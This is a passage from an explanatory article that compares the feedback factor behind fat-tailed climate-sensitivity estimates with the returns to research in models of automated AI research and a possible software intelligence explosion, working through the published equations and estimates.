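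Their average corresponds to a q of about −0.015. At f = 0.65, one doubling then causes 3.6°C of warming instead of 3.4°C. The equation loses its steady state at f = 0.85, where the gain formula gives 8°C. Average curvature therefore barely changes the middle of the distribution, but it replaces the tail above 8°C with outcomes that neither formula can calculate. Zaliapin and Ghil were right that the power law is an artefact of the linear approximation, but in most of these models, correcting for that increases the warming.

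### Priors and separate lines of evidence

Many long-tailed estimates from the early 2000s used a single kind of evidence. Annan and Hargreaves (2006) combined three kinds in *Using multiple observationally-based constraints to estimate climate sensitivity*, arguing that using only one amounts to claiming that no other useful evidence exists.

The warming of the twentieth century gives a best estimate of 3°C but a 95% range of 1 to 10°C, because pollution particles may have cancelled much of the greenhouse warming. The cooling after large volcanic eruptions gives 1.5 to 6°C, since a very sensitive climate would have stayed cool for years longer than observed. During the last ice age, the planet was about 6°C colder while receiving about 8.5 watts per square metre less heat. Scaling that to the 3.8 watts assumed for a doubling of carbon dioxide gives a best estimate of 2.7°C. A generous allowance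 for differences between a glacial climate and a warming one widened the ice-age range to between −0.6 and 6.1°C.

None of the three lines of evidence rules out 6°C. But if they are independent, Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence) allows the support from each to be multiplied. On Annan and Hargreaves's curves, twentieth-century warming supports 6°C about half as strongly as 3°C, volcanoes a tenth as strongly and the ice age a sixth as strongly. Together, they support 6°C less than 1% as strongly as 3°C. The combined 95% range is 1.7 to 4.9°C, with a 5% chance of more than 4.5°C. Annan and Hargreaves say they would not strongly defend even that 5%.

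The multiplication assumes that the three sources of evidence are independent. In *Comment on “Using multiple observationally-based constraints to estimate climate sensitivity”*, Henriksson, Arjas and colleagues (2010) criticized that assumption, along with the loose treatment of probability curves and likelihoods as interchangeable. In *Reply to Henriksson et al.'s comment*, Annan and Hargreaves (2011) defended independence as a reasonable approximation. A test in the original paper partly answers the criticism: replacing the volcanic and ice-age evidence with two more copies of the very wide twentieth-century curve still left the chance of exceeding 6°C below 4%. The test covers the risk that each source is weaker than it looks, but not that all three err in the same direction.

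Their other complaint is about the prior. *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2020) shows that many informal estimates can be rewritten as Bayesian calculations with an implicit prior. The choice of prior matters a great deal when the evidence is weak. The worked example, with f at 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, can serve as the evidence.

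| Before the evidence, equally likely | Chance of more than 6°C |
|---|---|
| Every value of f | 12% |
| Every warming up to 10°C | 30% |
| Every warming up to 20°C | 46% |

A seemingly neutral prior that treats all warmings up to 20°C as equally likely gives a 70% chance of more than 6°C before any evidence is considered, so a fat tail in the result comes largely from the prior. The choice of prior matters less with more evidence. Annan and Hargreaves found that a flat prior on the warming, combined with only the volcanic and ice-age evidence, put the 95th percentile at just 4.7°C. The prior can therefore explain much of the excess in the fattest published tails, but not the skew itself, which Roe and Baker obtained with every value of f equally likely.

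### The range since 2020

*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) is the largest attempt so far to combine the evidence. Its 25 authors use three lines of evidence, which are the physics of individual feedbacks, the historical record and past climates. They examine how one error could affect several lines at once, which was the weak point of the 2006 calculation, and they repeat their own calculation with different priors. They estimate the warming implied by the first 150 years of the planet's response to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, which approximates the full long-run response.

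The table converts their ranges and others into feedback factors, using 1.2°C for the warming without feedback.

| Estimate | Warming from a doubling | Probability inside the range | Feedback factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | At least 66% | 0.20 to 0.73 |
| Sherwood and colleagues | 2.6 to 3.9°C | 66% | 0.54 to 0.69 |
| Sherwood and colleagues | 2.3 to 4.7°C | 90% | 0.48 to 0.74 |
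| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4.0°C | At least 66% | 0.52 to 0.70 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.0 to 5.0°C | At least 90% | 0.40 to 0.76 |

Under less favorable assumptions, Sherwood and colleagues' 90% range widens to 2.0–5.7°C, which puts the upper limit of f at 0.79. The IPCC's best estimate in its Sixth Assessment Report was 3°C, or f = 0.6. The explainer *Climate sensitivity: where the numbers come from* gives the narrower of the IPCC's 2021 ranges, and Frontiers Planet Prize's *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models* gives the wider one.

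Researchers have since tried to narrow the range from both ends. Some have used satellite measurements of the heat the planet is gaining, mainly to test models with low sensitivity. Such tests can raise the bottom of the range but don't shorten the upper tail. *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st century warming* (Cooper et al., 2026) uses evidence from the Pliocene, about three million years ago, when carbon dioxide was last near today's level. Ice sheets, mountains and vegetation affected where past climates warmed and cooled, which altered the feedbacks. Correcting for this changes the estimates of present-day sensitivity drawn from those climates.

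The blog post *Climate Sensitivity: The Most Contestable Number* compares Cooper's range of 2.1 to 4.1°C (f between 0.43 and 0.71) with Bimpiri's range of 3 to 5°C. James Hansen, whose group has long argued for a high sensitivity, has a central value just above the overlap of these ranges. The post concludes that most of the serious disagreement is between about 3 and 4°C. That corresponds to f between 0.6 and 0.7, and even Bimpiri's upper limit of 5°C requires an f of only 0.76.

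The record warmth of 2023 and 2024 raised the question of whether the climate was more sensitive than the assessments allowed. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues included those years in a new estimate of the transient response, the warming reached by the time gradually rising carbon dioxide has doubled. They got about 1.8°C, the same as the IPCC's central figure. This is weak evidence about the tail, since much of the warming from a high f comes later, but it gives no sign of an upward shift.

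### Did the range refuse to narrow?

Between the IPCC's 2013 and 2021 reports, the width of the range with at least a 66% probability of containing climate sensitivity shrank from 3.0 to 1.5°C. Roe and Baker's forecast of little progress was wrong for the range as a whole but closer to the truth for the upper limit, which fell by 0.5°C while the lower limit rose by 1°C. In terms of f, the lower limit rose from 0.20 to 0.52, while the upper limit fell only from 0.73 to 0.70.

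A bell curve for f with a mean of 0.613 and a standard deviation of 0.081 reproduces both ranges in the 2020 assessment almost exactly. Sherwood and colleagues did not assume this simple model, so the match is a point in favor of Roe and Baker's description of the shape. The curve gives about a 7% chance of a sensitivity of 4.5 to 8°C, compared with 20% in the 2007 worked example.

Most of that fall comes from the lower mean. Had the standard deviation dropped from 0.13 to 0.081 with the mean still at 0.65, the chance would have gone from 20% to 14.5%. Roe and Baker were therefore right that narrowing f alone shifts this probability slowly. They did not allow for the possibility that research would also move the center, and it could as easily have moved the other way. (The 2007 example described the spread between climate models, not everything that scientists knew at the time, so the comparison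 is rough.)

Roe and Armour had expected progress to come from combining estimates or studying patterns across the globe, and Sherwood and colleagues credit their narrower range to agreement among three lines of evidence and a better understanding of the feedbacks. Agreement between models still calls for some caution, because Huybers found that strong cloud feedbacks in 12 model runs tended to go with weak feedbacks elsewhere. This compensation narrowed the models' 95% range from 1.9–8.0°C to 2.1–5.5°C. If it is real physics, the narrower model range is justified, but if it comes from how modellers tune their models, the upper limit of f is nearer 0.85 than 0.78.

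The 2020 distribution scores about 2 on Roe and Armour's measure of skew, half the score of the 2007 example. Its upper tail is still about twice as long as its lower one.

### What keeps f away from 1

Like Weitzman, Bloch-Johnson and colleagues rule out f above 1 because the preindustrial climate was stable, and this holds with or without the quadratic term. Stability alone allows f = 0.95, but then a lasting change of just 1 watt per square metre, from the sun for instance, would eventually shift the temperature by 6°C. Annan and Hargreaves mention a cold spell from 1645 to 1715, when the planet received somewhat less heat. A model with a sensitivity of 4.7°C, or f = 0.74, already seems to cool too much in simulations of that period.

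The ice age is a stronger test because the change in heat was large and lasted for thousands of years. Using the 2006 figures, f = 0.85 implies that the planet was about 18°C colder than in preindustrial times, and f = 0.9 implies 27°C. The evidence indicates about 6°C of cooling, and Annan and Hargreaves put the outer limit at 9°C. Sherwood and colleagues' strongest evidence against sensitivities above 4.5°C also comes from the ice age.

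Measurements of recent warming rule out much less than the planet's history does. That history plainly rules out a runaway, but the global averages available in 2011 could not quite do so. Roe and Armour estimated the heat that has gone into raising the temperature at 0.90 watts per square metre, with a standard deviation of 0.55. A normal distribution with those values has a 5% chance of being zero or less, which corresponds to a runaway, with f at 1 or above.

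The ice-age test can underestimate today's climate sensitivity. If feedbacks strengthen as the planet warms, they were weaker during the ice age, so the climate looks less sensitive than it is now. For f = 0.65 and q = −0.06, the quadratic gives an ice age 5.6°C colder than the original climate. Scaling that cooling in proportion to a doubling of CO2 suggests a sensitivity of 2.7°C, but the same equation gives 4.4°C for an actual doubling. With the average curvature from the 2021 study, the two figures are closer, at about 3.2°C and 3.6°C. The ice age can show that f was well below 1 then, but it is a weaker guide to how f will change in a climate several degrees warmer than today's, so evidence from warm periods such as the Pliocene is a useful check.

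## How does AI research feed back on itself, and where is the critical value?

The planet's history shows that the climate's feedback factor stayed well below 1. There is no comparable record for AI research, because it has never run without human researchers. To reason about its critical value, analysts therefore start with a model of how research produces better software and work out what changes once the software does the research.

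### From Good's explosion to returns on thinking

The statistician I. J. Good described the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that this machine could design better machines and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

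The argument shows that a feedback loop exists, but not that it leads to runaway improvement. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that successor designs one 5% better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Each successor is better than its designer, but none is as much as 22% better than the first machine.

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) expected self-improving AI some time between 1991 and 2045, and explained why progress would accelerate. If computers do the research, and a fixed amount of research doubles their power, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes four years, the next ones take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight years. This depends on the amount of research per doubling staying fixed. If each doubling needs twice as much research as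 the last, every doubling takes four years.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) made that the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked about the returns on reinvested thinking, meaning how much more thinking ability an AI gets back when it uses its thinking to improve that ability. His illustration is the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, where the key number, k, was the average number of neutrons that resulted from each neutron. While k was below 1, the neutron level rose after every adjustment and then settled, much like the microphone with f below 1. Then Enrico Fermi pulled a control rod out a little further, k reached 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reaction down.

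Yudkowsky used k as a metaphor for three positions on AI. The "intelligence fizzle" is the view that problems get harder so quickly that reinvestment yields little. If returns grow only as the logarithm of effort, a million units of thinking might yield an improvement of 20 units, and adding those 20 to the original million would yield almost no further improvement. The "intelligence combustion" view is based on the world economy, where clever people have reinvested their discoveries for many decades and growth has been roughly exponential. On this view, replacing human brains with computers would change the growth rate, but growth would remain roughly exponential.

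Yudkowsky defends the third position, the "intelligence explosion". Human evolution did not need exponentially more selection for each gain in thinking ability, and people have never been able to use the gains from science to make their brains larger or faster, as an AI could. Evolution is weak evidence about engineering, though, because the two search for improvements in such different ways. Yudkowsky also said that the reactor was only a simple starting example, and he called for equations for the returns.

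### Building the equation

Economists already had a suitable one. Charles Jones had proposed it in 1995, and it explains why economic growth held roughly steady through the twentieth century even though the number of researchers grew exponentially. For AI it reads

rate of improvement = constant × L^λ × S^(1 − β)

where S is the level of AI software and L is the amount of research labour.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) count the level of software as doubled when an improvement helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to run each copy clearly qualifies. If an improvement makes each copy cleverer, someone has to judge how many extra copies it is worth, which is partly guesswork.

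The power λ represents duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, some of them pursue the same idea or wait for each other's results. Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6, though they say they know of no good evidence for this value. At 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.5, and multiplying it by ten speeds up progress by a factor of about 4. This penalty applies to extra researchers working side by side, but not to a researcher who thinks twice as fast and so gets through the same steps in half the time.

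The power 1 − β represents the effect of past discoveries on new ones. Its meaning is clearer after dividing both sides by S, which gives the percentage rate of growth:

growth rate = constant × L^λ / S^β

If β were zero, a team of constant size would improve software by the same percentage every year. With β at 0.5, the yearly improvement falls to half that percentage once software is four times as good, and to a tenth once it is a hundred times as good. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find, presumably because researchers find the easy ones first. This is normal in research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that constant growth has required ever more effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

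So far the equation contains no AI researchers, and with a fixed human team growth always slows down. Now let AI do all the research. Better software means more or better AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows in proportion to S. Putting S in place of L gives

growth rate = constant × S^(λ − β)

Each doubling of software now has two opposing effects. The larger research force multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of new ideas divides it by 2^β. Which effect wins depends only on whether λ is larger than β, or in other words on whether their ratio exceeds 1:

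r = λ/β

This ratio is the returns to research, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The two definitions agree if effort grows exponentially. Software can then grow at a constant rate only if L^λ rises as fast as S^β, so λ times the growth rate of labour must equal β times the growth rate of software. Software therefore grows r = λ/β times as fast as labour. Cumulative effort eventually grows at the same rate as labour, so software doubles r times each time cumulative effort doubles.

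That means r can be measured before AI research is automated. If the number of researchers grew by 20% a year and software improved by 30% a year, r would be about 1.5, and we wouldn't need to know λ or β separately. In practice, r is much harder to measure than this example suggests.

### Three kinds of growth

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives a toy example. A single AI writes one research paper a month. The first two papers make AI twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs, which together write two papers a month. Whether the next doubling takes less time than the first depends on how many papers it needs.

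| Papers needed for the first three doublings | Months taken by each | Long-run r | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 | Growth slows |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | Exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 | Growth accelerates |

Research gets harder in every row. In the last row, the number of papers needed per doubling rises by half each time, but the number of AIs doubles, so each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. These shrinking times form the same kind of series as the microphone's returning sounds, and they add up to exactly 8 months. At that moment, called the blow-up date, the equation gives infinitely good software. Real software must have a ceiling, so r has to fall below 1 before then.

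With r below 1, software keeps improving without limit, but by a smaller percentage each month. The microphone with f below 1, by contrast, reaches a final loudness. Forethought calls the software case a "fizzle", which understates the improvement. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as good in less than a year. Someone watching only the first few months would struggle to tell an r slightly below 1 from one slightly above it.

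If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, but r would have that value only by coincidence. Forethought notes that growth might still hover around a constant rate if people put up barriers whenever AI seemed to be improving too fast and removed them whenever it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted restrictions during the Covid pandemic.

Above the critical value, AI research and a nuclear reactor grow differently. In a reactor, any constant k above 1 produces exponential growth, because each neutron leads to the same number of new ones however many are already present. In AI research, growth is faster than exponential when r is above 1. A research result usually improves software by some percentage, not by a fixed amount, so a growing research force raises the percentage rate of improvement.

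In the model, fully automating AI research closes the loop but does not guarantee an explosion, so Good's "unquestionably" was wrong. If r is 0.7, for example, the loop is too weak for growth to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues note that some writers have treated full automation as enough to guarantee an explosion. Solomonoff's halving times do follow from the equation if λ is 1 and β is 0, meaning that researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find.

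The equation assumes that a doubling of effort always produces the same number of doublings, and Forethought offers several reasons to accept this. Many technologies follow a similar rule. The cost of transistors and solar panels, for example, has fallen by a roughly constant percentage with every doubling of cumulative production, in some cases for decades. The efficiency of AI software has also grown roughly exponentially while the number of AI researchers did the same. But learning from production isn't the same as learning from research, and none of these records covers a period in which the researchers were machines. Forethought itself lists the formula among the more likely sources of a mistake that would overturn its analysis. The three regimes still appear under the weaker assumption used by Cunningham and colleagues, who let the powers vary as software improves. Whether growth is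 accelerating at a given moment then depends on the powers' values at that moment.

### A fixed supply of chips

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and new chips take time to make. Davidson and Houlden therefore ask what happens if the supply of chips stays constant after AI takes over the research. They split research input into labour L and experimental compute C:

research input = L^α × C^(1 − α)

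The weight α measures how much of the work of research comes from thinking, as opposed to running experiments. They set it at 0.5, so doubling the labour with the same chips raises research input by a factor of about 1.4. The λ penalty for duplicated effort then applies to this combined input. Since C is constant, it drops out, and the growth rate becomes

growth rate = constant × S^(λα − β)

The competition is now between λα and β, and the returns to research are

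r = λα/β

The product λα, written p, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles if the amount of parallel research labour suddenly doubles. With λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5, p is 0.3, so doubling AI labour speeds up progress by only about 23%.

Davidson and Houlden's central values are p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, which imply a β of 0.25. If compute for experiments could grow as fast as the AI workforce, the same λ and β would give r = 2.4. Holding the chips fixed halves r, which brings it close to the critical value of 1. If experiments mattered somewhat more, so that α was below about 0.42, r would drop below 1. This is only an illustration, because Davidson and Houlden calculated β from r and p instead of measuring it, and a different α might come with a different β.

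The formula for research input also assumes that each doubling of labour helps by the same factor, however scarce chips become. This could easily overstate the gain when a million AI researchers share the chips that a thousand used before. If they spend most of their time waiting for experiments, the effective α shrinks as their number grows, and r shrinks with it. But cleverer researchers may design smaller experiments or abandon bad ones earlier, and more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Forethought expects these remedies to reduce the loss but not eliminate it.

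Whether progress accelerates after AI takes over research doesn't depend on how fast it is going at that point. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 AIs that think 30 times as fast. The thirtyfold increase in numbers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or about 2.8. The thirtyfold increase in thinking speed, which avoids the penalty for duplication, speeds it up by a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Together they make progress about 15 times as fast. Progress then slows from that higher speed if r is below 1 and accelerates further if r is above 1, so a large initial jump is not evidence that r exceeds 1.

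### Two different numbers called r

Many papers on runaway growth start from a shorter equation:

rate of improvement = constant × S^m

The power m is the growth exponent. The philosopher Toby Ord calls it r, the same letter that Forethought and Davidson and Houlden use for the returns to research. In the model with fixed chips, m is 1 + λα − β. Since λα is p and β is p/r, this is the same as

m = 1 + p(1 − 1/r)

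Both numbers pass 1 at the same point, so either one can be used to tell whether growth accelerates. But confusing them leads to large errors in estimating how quickly it accelerates, because each doubling of software takes 2^(1 − m) times as long as the one before, and m depends on p as well as on r.

| Returns to research r | m if p = 1 | Length of each doubling relative to the last | m if p = 0.3 | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
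|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.35 | 0.87 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.63 | 1.2 | 0.87 |
| Infinite (β = 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.81 |

The columns for p = 1 match Forethought's illustrations, which leave out duplicated effort and experimental compute. The columns for p = 0.3 use Davidson and Houlden's central value. At r = 3, Forethought's doubling times fall from 30 days to 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8, but with p = 0.3 the fifth doubling takes 17 days. Duplicated effort and scarce chips bring m closer to 1 whether it starts above or below, making both the explosion and the fizzle more gradual.

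Confusing returns to research, r, with the growth exponent, m, can cause a large error. If p is 0.3 and r is 1.2, m is only 1.05, and the doublings up to the blow-up date together take 29 times as long as the first one. An m of 1.2 corresponds to an r of 3, and the doublings then take only about 8 times as long as the first. Unlike r, m also has an upper limit of 1 + p, which it could not exceed even if ideas never got harder to find.

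### Several loops at once

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI research as a network, in which an arrow runs from one quantity to another if the first helps produce the second. Each arrow has a strength, the percentage by which the second quantity rises when the first rises by 1%. A loop's strength is the product of its arrows' strengths. If 1% better algorithms make AI 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capable AI speeds up algorithm research by 0.5%, the loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

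Across loops, the strengths add. Software has at least two, since existing algorithms affect the search for new ones directly, with a strength of 1 − β, and also indirectly by making the AI researchers more capable. Growth accelerates if the total exceeds 1. With β at 0.5 the direct loop has a strength of 0.5, and the loop in the example brings the total to 0.9, just short of acceleration. In the simple model this total is the growth exponent m. (A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts AI research below the critical value as of September 2026, though getting closer.)

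The network also helps show how an acceleration could stall. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI researchers are good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%. Even making it infinitely efficient would cut the total by only 50%, so the loop weakens as that process improves. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as when it makes an existing program run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where checking takes more.

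An acceleration could also be narrow. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, and that ability may grow much faster than those needed elsewhere in the economy, perhaps because data on other kinds of work are scarce. Software might then improve rapidly by every measure in the model while most other work changed slowly. The value of r describes only AI research, so a value above 1 isn't enough to show that the rest of the world would change quickly too.

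### Software, chips and the economy

Holding chips constant isolates the software loop, but AI can also help design better chips, and richer AI companies can buy more of them. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) analyse these loops together in a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. In their model, research in one field can raise the productivity of research in another, and higher economic output pays for more computing power. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the software, hardware and economic loops exceeds 1, even if no single loop reaches 1.

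A version with only software and chips shows why they add. The amount of AI labour depends on the quality of the software multiplied by the computing power it runs on, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of software and hardware. Suppose AI labour has a weight of a in research, and human labour, which stays constant, has the rest. Research effort then grows a times as fast as AI labour. Software grows r times as fast as research effort, with its own value of r, and hardware does the same with another. Adding the two gives

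growth of AI labour = a × (r for software + r for hardware) × growth of AI labour

Steady growth is possible only if a times the sum of the two returns equals 1. Above that, AI labour produces more growth than it needs to sustain itself, and the process accelerates. (With more quantities, each helping to build several others, the exact test uses a table of all the strengths, and the critical value applies to the table's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the whole network amplifies balanced growth.)

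Davidson and colleagues' calibration gives the following thresholds.

| Where AI takes over part of the work | Share at which growth becomes explosive |
|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Everywhere | 13% |
| Software research only | Full automation sits exactly on the line |

The low figures come mostly from hardware. The table fits the simple sum if the returns are about 1 for software and 5 for hardware, which gives thresholds of 1/5, or 20%, for hardware alone and 1/(1 + 5), or 17%, for both together. Historical data give some support for the hardware figure. Forethought reports that between 2006 and 2022 the cost of computing on graphics chips, the kind used for AI, halved about five times for every doubling of cumulative research spending, though it warns that this estimate may be too high. If the true value were 3, the thresholds would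 be 33% for hardware alone and 25% with software. Both are still far below full automation, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact number.

How much AI can speed up research depends heavily on what happens to the work that AI does not do. In the formula, unlimited AI labour with a weight of 20% can raise research output without limit, even if the number of human researchers never changes. But if every project consists of steps that must be completed in order, and AI does a fifth of the work instantly, projects take four fifths as long. Research then speeds up by a quarter at most, however good the AI becomes at its share. Real research lies somewhere between these extremes. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that if AI lacks the taste to choose good research directions, the people who have it become the bottleneck. A threshold of 13% is therefore a weight in a formula that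 assumes flexible substitution, and is not comparable to the percentage of code that AI writes.

The thresholds also don't indicate timing. Chip research takes effect only after someone builds factories and installs the new machines, and money from economic growth faces similar delays. The software loop avoids those delays, but it is the weakest in this calibration, and even with full automation it only just reaches the critical value. Adding any other loop, however slow, pushes the total past that value.

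## Do the AI models contain the same formula as the climate model?

Both subjects have a critical value of 1, but that doesn't show that they share a formula. The climate formula gives the final size of a response. The growth equation for AI software can be used to calculate how fast software will improve in the long run, how fast it will be improving or how good it will be at a given date, and when the equation reaches infinity. Each of these calculations involves dividing by one minus a quantity, but the quantity is different in each case, so the fat tail appears in different places.

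The derivations below start from the published equations, but they do not come from any published comparison with the climate.

| Quantity | Formula | What takes the place of f | Where the fat tail lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth with research partly automated | r(1 − a)n/(1 − ar) | ar | Fast growth |
| Growth rate at time t after full automation | g/(1 − (m − 1)gt) | (m − 1)gt | Fast growth |
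| Time from full automation to blow-up | (1/pg)/(1 − 1/r) | 1/r | Long waits |
| Level at time t after full automation | Starting level/(1 − (m − 1)gt)^(1/(m − 1)) | (m − 1)gt | High levels |

As before, r is the returns to research, m is the growth exponent, a is the weight of AI labour in research, and p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel research labour doubles. The growth rate of the number of human researchers is n, and the growth rate of software just after full automation is g. The supply of chips stays constant throughout.

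### Steady growth while people still do part of the research

Suppose AI labour has a fixed weight a in research and human labour has the rest. AI labour grows as fast as software, at a rate G, so research labour as a whole grows at (1 − a)n + aG. In steady growth, software grows r times as fast as research labour:

G = r × [(1 − a)n + aG]

G appears on both sides because some of the growth in software returns as growth in research labour. Roe's derivation of the gain starts from an equation of the same form. Here the original push is r(1 − a)n, and f is ar. Solving for G gives

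G = r(1 − a)n/(1 − ar)

This is the climate formula, and it likewise holds only while f is below 1. If r is 1.2 and AI has half the weight in research, f is 0.6 and the gain is 2.5. The IPCC's best estimate for the climate also corresponds to an f of 0.6.

The numerator in the climate model is the 1.2°C of warming without feedback, which doesn't depend on f. In the AI models, giving AI more weight in research raises f but also gives human researchers less weight, which shrinks the numerator. The table shows both effects for r = 1.2.

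| Weight of AI labour (a) | f = ar | Gain | Push, r(1 − a)n | Steady growth of software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.2n | 1.2n |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.9n | 1.3n |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.6n | 1.5n |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.3n | 3n |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 25 | 0.24n | 6n |
| 0.83 or more | 1 or more | None | 0.2n or less | No steady growth |

A gain of 2.5 therefore raises long-run growth by only a quarter, from 1.2n to 1.5n. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel, and partial automation doesn't change long-run growth at all. If r is 0.7, giving AI half the weight actually lowers steady growth, from 0.7n to about 0.54n. Automation replaces an input that grows at the rate n with one that grows at the rate G, and when r is below 1, software grows more slowly than the research staff. (AI labour can still raise the level of software along the way. The formula covers only the long-run growth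 rate.)

Near the critical value, though, the denominator approaches zero, and uncertainty about r gives steady growth the same kind of tail as climate sensitivity. Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6 with a log-uniform distribution, so it is as likely to be between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. With a at 0.5, the chance of steady growth is 4.3% above 10n, 2.2% above 20n and 1.1% above 40n. The chance halves each time the threshold doubles, so the tail index is 1. There is also a 27% chance that r is 2 or more, in which case steady growth doesn't exist.

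The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues that put AI research below the critical value also gives an estimate of the current feedback factor, f. They measure AI capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on many benchmarks. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. Dividing 9 by 15 gives an f of 0.6, so if nothing changed, the loop would multiply the growth that comes from outside inputs by about 2.5. They also find that the loop has been getting stronger, so f is rising.

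The same formula is also hidden inside r. Cunningham and colleagues derive the returns to research by dividing the effect of research effort by one minus the strength of the direct loop from existing software to new software. With Davidson and Houlden's central values,

r = 0.3/(1 − 0.75) = 1.2

A direct loop with a strength of 0.75 has a gain of 4, which turns a push of 0.3 into an r of 1.2. With a strength of 0.70, r would be 1.0, and with 0.80 it would be 1.5. A small error in the loop's strength becomes a larger error in r, and dividing by 1 − ar magnifies it again. Estimating r directly from growth rates avoids the first magnification, but it requires measuring research effort accurately.

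How far this exact match applies to real research depends on whether *a* stays fixed as AI labour becomes abundant, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a reason to doubt that it does. Tadepalli treats research as many different tasks, some of which only people can do. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output to only about 6 times what the human staff could produce alone. If AI can do 90%, the limit is about 370 times. As research approaches either limit, extra AI labour adds less and less, so *a* shrinks and *f* falls towards zero. Growth can keep accelerating only if AI keeps taking over new tasks.

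Research also takes a long time to reach steady growth. In the growth equation, the gap between actual and steady growth eventually closes at a rate of p(1 − a)n. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that staff numbers at leading AI companies at least doubled every year from 2023 to 2025. Even at that pace, with p at 0.3 and a at 0.5, halving the gap takes nearly 7 years. The AI share of research would almost certainly change before then, so this version of the formula describes a state that research may never reach.

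### The growth rate at a given date

Once AI does all the research, the push from human researchers disappears, and the percentage growth rate of software is constant × S^(m − 1), where S is its level. Working out how fast this rate changes as S grows gives

change in growth rate = (m − 1) × (growth rate)²

If growth starts at g, then after a time t it has become

growth rate = g/(1 − (m − 1)gt)

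The same gain formula appears here, with f = (m − 1)gt. In the climate model, f stays constant while the planet warms towards its final temperature, but here it changes steadily with time. If m is even slightly above 1, f eventually reaches the critical value. If m is below 1, f becomes increasingly negative and growth slows.

Under Davidson and Houlden's central assumptions, software doubles every 3 months before full automation, which then makes progress 8 times as fast. The first doubling after automation therefore takes 0.375 months, or about 11 days. With p at 0.3 and no ceiling on software, the growth rate then changes as follows.

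| Returns to research (r) | Growth after 3 months, as a multiple of g | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | Past blow-up |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | Past blow-up | Past blow-up |
| 2 | 4.7 | Past blow-up | Past blow-up |

As f approaches 1, errors are magnified as they are in the climate. After ten months, the growth rate is 7.7 times its initial value if r is 1.19, 10.9 times if r is 1.20 and 18 times if r is 1.21. No available method can measure r to two decimal places.

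The formula is the same, but the process behind it differs from the one Roe and Baker described. In their linear climate model, an f just above 1 makes the temperature grow without limit, but the warming is still finite on any given date. The AI equation reaches infinity on a particular date because its feedback strengthens as growth speeds up. It is closer to the quadratic version of the climate equation with a negative q, in which warming strengthens the feedbacks that cause it. Both equations contain a squared term that pushes the response further from balance.

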